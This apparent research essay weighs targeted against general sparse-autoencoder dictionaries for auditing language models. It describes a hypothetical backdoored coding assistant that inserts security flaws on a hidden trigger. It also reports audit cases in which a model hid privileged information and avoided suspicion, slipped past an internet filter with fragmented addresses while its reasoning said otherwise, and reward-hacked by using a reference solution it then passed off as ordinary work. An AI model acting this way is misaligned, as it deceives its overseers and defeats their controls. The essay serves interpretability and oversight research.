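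In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Neel Nanda listed three early hopes for dictionaries: that they would find "unknown unknowns" (concepts nobody had thought to look for), represent each concept crisply, and ideally decompose the activations completely. Nanda still considers the first hope promising, though weaker on its own, and sees his team's experiments as tests of the other two.

A dictionary can fulfil one of these hopes without the others. A dictionary that left 30% of the variance unexplained would still lead to a discovery if it had a clear latent for a form of deception nobody had described. If a dictionary reconstructed everything through unreadable latents, it would be complete but of little use to someone looking for deception.

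Targeting a domain mainly makes the set of discovered concepts less complete, as the forgetting in the SAE Boost experiments showed. Researchers can still discover concepts inside the domain, but they are much less likely to find any outside it. Targeting could make latents represent concepts more or less cleanly, because extra examples help latents converge, while narrow text makes latents for combinations of concepts more likely.

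Weighting examples by their loss doesn't narrow discovery, because nobody has to choose which inputs matter. But it loses some average reconstruction quality and is more likely to make the representation less clean, as in the physics experiment, where tilting seemed to make latents coarser. Weighting by importance requires a person to choose the inputs, so it narrows discovery as choosing a domain does.

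A label helps the autoencoder represent a known concept, but not discover unlabeled ones. The free latents can still discover those, but a strong label loss may worsen their reconstruction, as happened with the labels for personal information.

### The argument from unforeseen failures

The case against targeting rests on three premises:

1. The most harmful failures of an AI system may be ones nobody has foreseen.
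2. A targeted dictionary covers only what someone named, whether as a subject, an example or a concept.
3. Nobody can name a failure they have not foreseen.

A targeted dictionary cannot rule out problems outside its domain. For example, an auditor might find no sign of trouble in a bioweapons dictionary even though the model is sabotaging code.

The conclusion is right, but it also applies to general dictionaries. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary lacked latents for many of London's boroughs, so an auditor who found nothing alarming in it could not have ruled out that it also lacked a latent for an alarming concept. The practical question is whether a general dictionary is more likely than a targeted one to contain an unforeseen concept.

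The second premise is also too strong. A domain contains many concepts that nobody listed when choosing it, and latents for familiar concepts can activate on an unfamiliar failure. If a model hides its mistakes in a way nobody predicted, an ordinary latent for concealment might still activate.

### A hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger

Suppose a coding assistant inserts a security flaw whenever a file mentions one company, and nobody knows this. An auditor would have no examples to seed retrieval with or to label as positive.

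A general dictionary would probably miss the behaviour as well. If the company's name makes up one in 50 million tokens of web text, it falls below the largest Sonnet dictionary's cut-off of roughly one in 12 million. Even if the name had a latent, that latent would look like any other company's. A latent for the computation that leads the assistant to insert the flaw would reveal more, but that computation may never occur on web pages. If it never occurs in the training text, widening the dictionary would not help.

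Records of the assistant's own work are more promising. Suppose the company comes up in one coding session in 10,000, each session has 1,000 tokens, and the decision affects the activations on ten of them. Its frequency is then

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000 \times 1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

which is about the cut-off for a dictionary with a million live latents. The auditor has chosen a domain, coding sessions with this assistant, without naming the company or the flaw. Choosing text by where a model works can therefore make an unforeseen concept more frequent. Choosing it by suspected danger helps only if the suspicion is right.

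Someone would still have to notice the latent. At one latent a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about eight years to review a million of them. A language model could explain them faster, but if the flaw were subtle, it might describe the important one as a latent for ordinary code.

### Discovering concepts inside a chosen domain

The team behind Anthropic's bioweapons classifier made a small discovery within a domain when it came across the latent for academic formatting. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, make a general case for using dictionaries to discover concepts. They distinguish tasks where a known concept is the input, such as detecting flattery or steering a model away from it, from tasks where the concept is the output, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

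When the concept is already known, simpler methods such as probes have usually beaten sparse autoencoders, partly because the autoencoders' reconstructions lose information. Prompting is also a strong alternative for steering, because developers train language models to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a steering prompt produces a list of candidate concepts to test against an outcome.

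Their main example comes from earlier work by Movva and others on generating hypotheses. The researchers trained a dictionary on embeddings of texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and the engagement each received. They selected latents that predicted the outcome and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis about which headlines do well. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models and direct prompting, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

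An unreliable latent does less harm here than in a monitor. If a latent responds to only half the headlines about protests, a monitor that relies on it will miss the other half. The same latent can still suggest that protests affect engagement, and researchers can then label every headline by whether it is about protests and test the relationship without the latent.

This work supports some kinds of targeting. The dictionaries trained on particular datasets were domain dictionaries, and the one trained on US Congress speeches had latents for postal reform, the debt ceiling and North Dakota, which nobody had to list in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues contrast dictionaries with concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts chosen before training. A supervised latent is closer to a concept bottleneck, because its concept is also chosen in advance.

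The domain still limits what researchers can find. In a discussion of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a commenter described training a dictionary only on chess data, using a version of Pythia fine-tuned for chess. All of the dictionary's latents concerned chess.

The position paper also uses "unknown" in a weaker sense than the argument from unforeseen failures does. Even a familiar concept counts as unknown if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it answers the question. For example, a researcher may not know that surprise predicts clicks. The search is also manageable because researchers can use an outcome such as clicks to pick a few relevant latents out of thousands. The coding assistant has no such outcome, since nobody has noticed its flaws.

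Some of the other successes they cite also started from something to explain. In one, researchers asked how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". A close relative of a sparse autoencoder had a unit for "rabbit" that was active before the model began the second line, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. The researchers had not specified "rabbit" in advance, but they knew which few tokens to examine. In another, researchers used dictionaries to find that human preference data for training chat models often favoured toxic responses. That finding is relevant to safety and seems to have surprised them, but the raters' choices gave them an outcome to predict.

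### Choices built into a general dictionary

General dictionaries also reflect their designers' choices of training text, width and how many latents may be active. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, training is sensitive to the starting values and to how the decoder is normalised. Poor settings can leave latents that duplicate or absorb one another.

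*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares several of these choices using dictionaries for GPT-2 small. It counts a latent as matched if the other dictionary has a sufficiently similar decoder direction. The first three rows below are for dictionaries trained on OpenWebText:

| What differed between the dictionaries | Share of latents matched |
|---|---|
| Random start, with 12,288 latents | 55% |
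| Design (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54–60% |
| Number of latents active per token | 43–56% |
| Training text, across five pairs of datasets | 6–29% |

The lowest figure comes from comparing children's stories with RedPajama, a broad public collection of text. But even between dictionaries trained on RedPajama and the Pile, which is also broad, only 29% of latents matched. These comparisons cover one small model and few random starts, so small differences in the table mean little. The effect of the text is still too large to dismiss, and it shows that dictionaries described as "general" can be quite different from each other.

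The larger dictionary contained most of the smaller one's directions, along with many others. About 89% of the latents in the 3,072-latent dictionary had a match in the 12,288-latent dictionary, but only 26% of the larger dictionary's latents had a match in the smaller one. Some of the additional latents may be finer divisions of the same concepts.

Different random starts might seem to offer a way to fill the gaps. If each run finds a different subset of the model's concepts, an auditor could train several dictionaries and combine them. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia 160M. With 42% of latents shared between a typical pair, a simple model would give every latent a 42% chance of reappearing in each new run. The chance of its being absent from all eight other dictionaries would be

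$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 1.3\%.$$

The actual share was about 35%. Some latents reappear easily and others hardly ever do, so extra runs find the missing latents much more slowly than the simple model predicts. The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell as runs were added, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some of the latents with no close match in another dictionary were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to show the contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that an interpretable, fairly specific latent can depend on the random initialization. The proportion of shared latents fell as dictionaries got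 wider and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up the activations but should not be treated as an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

Losing many of the unstable latents would matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues found that explanations of unstable GPT-2 latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. The researchers also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Selecting latents this way can make a dictionary more reproducible, but it could also discard rare concepts, because unstable latents are active less often on average.

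The evidence on safety concepts is thinner. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed from its dictionary of 1 million latents and found seven counterparts among those listed from the dictionary of 34 million. There was a counterpart for biological weapons but none for the steps in building a nuclear weapon, such as enrichment. The post treats this as a sign that dictionaries do not consistently find important concepts. However, both lists are published examples and may be incomplete. One commenter was 80% confident that searching the whole larger dictionary would find at least some of the missing concepts.

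This weakens the claim that targeting gives up a complete view that a general dictionary offers, but some omissions are still more worrying than others. A concept missed because of the random initialization may appear in the next run, but one absent from the chosen text will be missed every time. Researchers choose targeted text using their beliefs about what is dangerous, so it is also likely to omit the dangers they failed to imagine.

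An auditor can reduce this loss by keeping the general dictionary and adding a residual one. This preserves existing coverage but uses compute and reading time that could have gone into a wider general dictionary.

### Known concepts that no data isolates

The argument from unforeseen failures assumes that much of a dictionary's value lies in finding such failures. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding them. He thinks most of the value lies in overseeing parts of a model's thinking that no available data isolates. In one of his examples, a model might report either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks its human judge believes. Both possibilities are known in advance and don't need to be discovered, but it is hard to tell which answer the model is reporting.

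Suppose the judge is right about all 1,000 labelled questions. Answering correctly and answering as the judge would then give the same result every time, so a label loss cannot determine which one a supervised latent follows. An unsupervised dictionary might learn a separate latent for each if its training text included situations where the two differ, such as a student repeating a teacher's mistake to please the teacher. A dictionary trained only on the 1,000 questions would have no such examples and might learn one latent for both.

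The biographies experiment worked similarly. Gender and profession were correlated in the labelled data, but the dictionaries were trained on the Pile, where the two vary more independently, so the dictionaries could have separate latents for gender and profession. Narrow targeting could remove this advantage. When labelled data contains a correlation like this, the dictionary should be trained on text that is more varied than that data.

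Another participant in the discussion doubted that such problems would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The objection is reasonable when people can check the answers, because they can write questions that the judge gets wrong, but it is less convincing when the model can answer questions that no available labeler can check.

Marks also doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than a rough version. On that view, losing completeness matters little. It matters much more to people who saw dictionaries as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan to make models safe by accounting for everything they represent. Targeting means giving up that plan to focus on a few subjects, although general dictionaries were already far from achieving it.

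### Searching the data or selecting latents after training

An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour may not need a dictionary. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), investigators played an auditing game in which they looked for a model's concealed objective. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline. He took this mainly as evidence that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

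Like targeting, semantic search is limited by what someone thinks to look for. But running a new query takes much less compute than training a new dictionary, so an auditor can try hundreds of them. Semantic search requires access to the training data, and it works best when the data contains text that resembles the objective. It would help less if the objective emerged from rewards during training and no passage in the data described it.

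*Safe-SAIL* (2026) trains its dictionary without supervision and applies targeting afterward, by selecting the latents related to safety and explaining those. This limits the work of explanation without restricting what the dictionary can learn. If a new concern arises, a researcher can select different latents from the same dictionary. But selection after training cannot supply a latent that the dictionary never learned, which was the original problem with bioweapons. Selection also still requires researchers to name their concerns, so the dictionary might contain a latent for an unforeseen failure that nobody ever selects.

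### Dictionaries and probes in Anthropic's 2026 audits

In 2026, Anthropic used dictionary latents to examine cases of misbehaviour by its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, an earlier version of the model was told not to read certain database records, but its overly broad search accidentally revealed the answer to its task. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, followed by latents for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation as the model hid what it had done.

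Familiar concepts therefore helped to describe an unusual failure, which is evidence against the premise that a dictionary covers only failures someone has named. But the researchers started from a transcript that showed the misconduct, and the latents helped them interpret it. Finding the misconduct among ordinary transcripts is harder.

The same investigation found that a latent's name can be a poor guide to its effects. One latent seemed to represent unsafe and risky code. Amplifying it strongly made the model less likely to search for credentials it was not allowed to use, often because the model refused to continue. The researchers suggest that the latent represented disapproval of the action as well as the action itself. A targeted latent could mislead in the same way if someone checked only the text that activated it.

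The researchers also struggled to use latents to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In some cases, a simple text search was again useful. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the behaviour led them to the cause, although they already knew what behaviour they were trying to explain.

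This audit does not establish that targeted dictionaries are in regular use. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, describes the dictionary as trained on activations from a middle layer of a snapshot of the model from post-training, but does not specify whether the text was broad or chosen for its relevance to safety.

By June, Anthropic was relying mainly on other tools. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, the team trained probes for concerns it had specified in advance, including dishonesty, reward hacking and awareness of being evaluated. It ran these probes on every transcript during most of post-training. An AI investigator then examined the concerning transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short written descriptions.

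The natural language autoencoder does part of the discovery, because its descriptions are not limited to a fixed list of latents. In one case, a model that was told not to access the internet directly split a web address into fragments, while its visible reasoning described a harmless connection check. From the model's activations, the autoencoder described this as a trick to get past the filter. Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be invented, so they need checking against other evidence.

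A targeted probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model had found and used the reference solution to its coding task, then presented the work as ordinary engineering. Nobody had trained the probe to detect reward hacking, but reward hacking was already on the list of concerns. Detecting a kind of failure that was not on the list would be a harder test.
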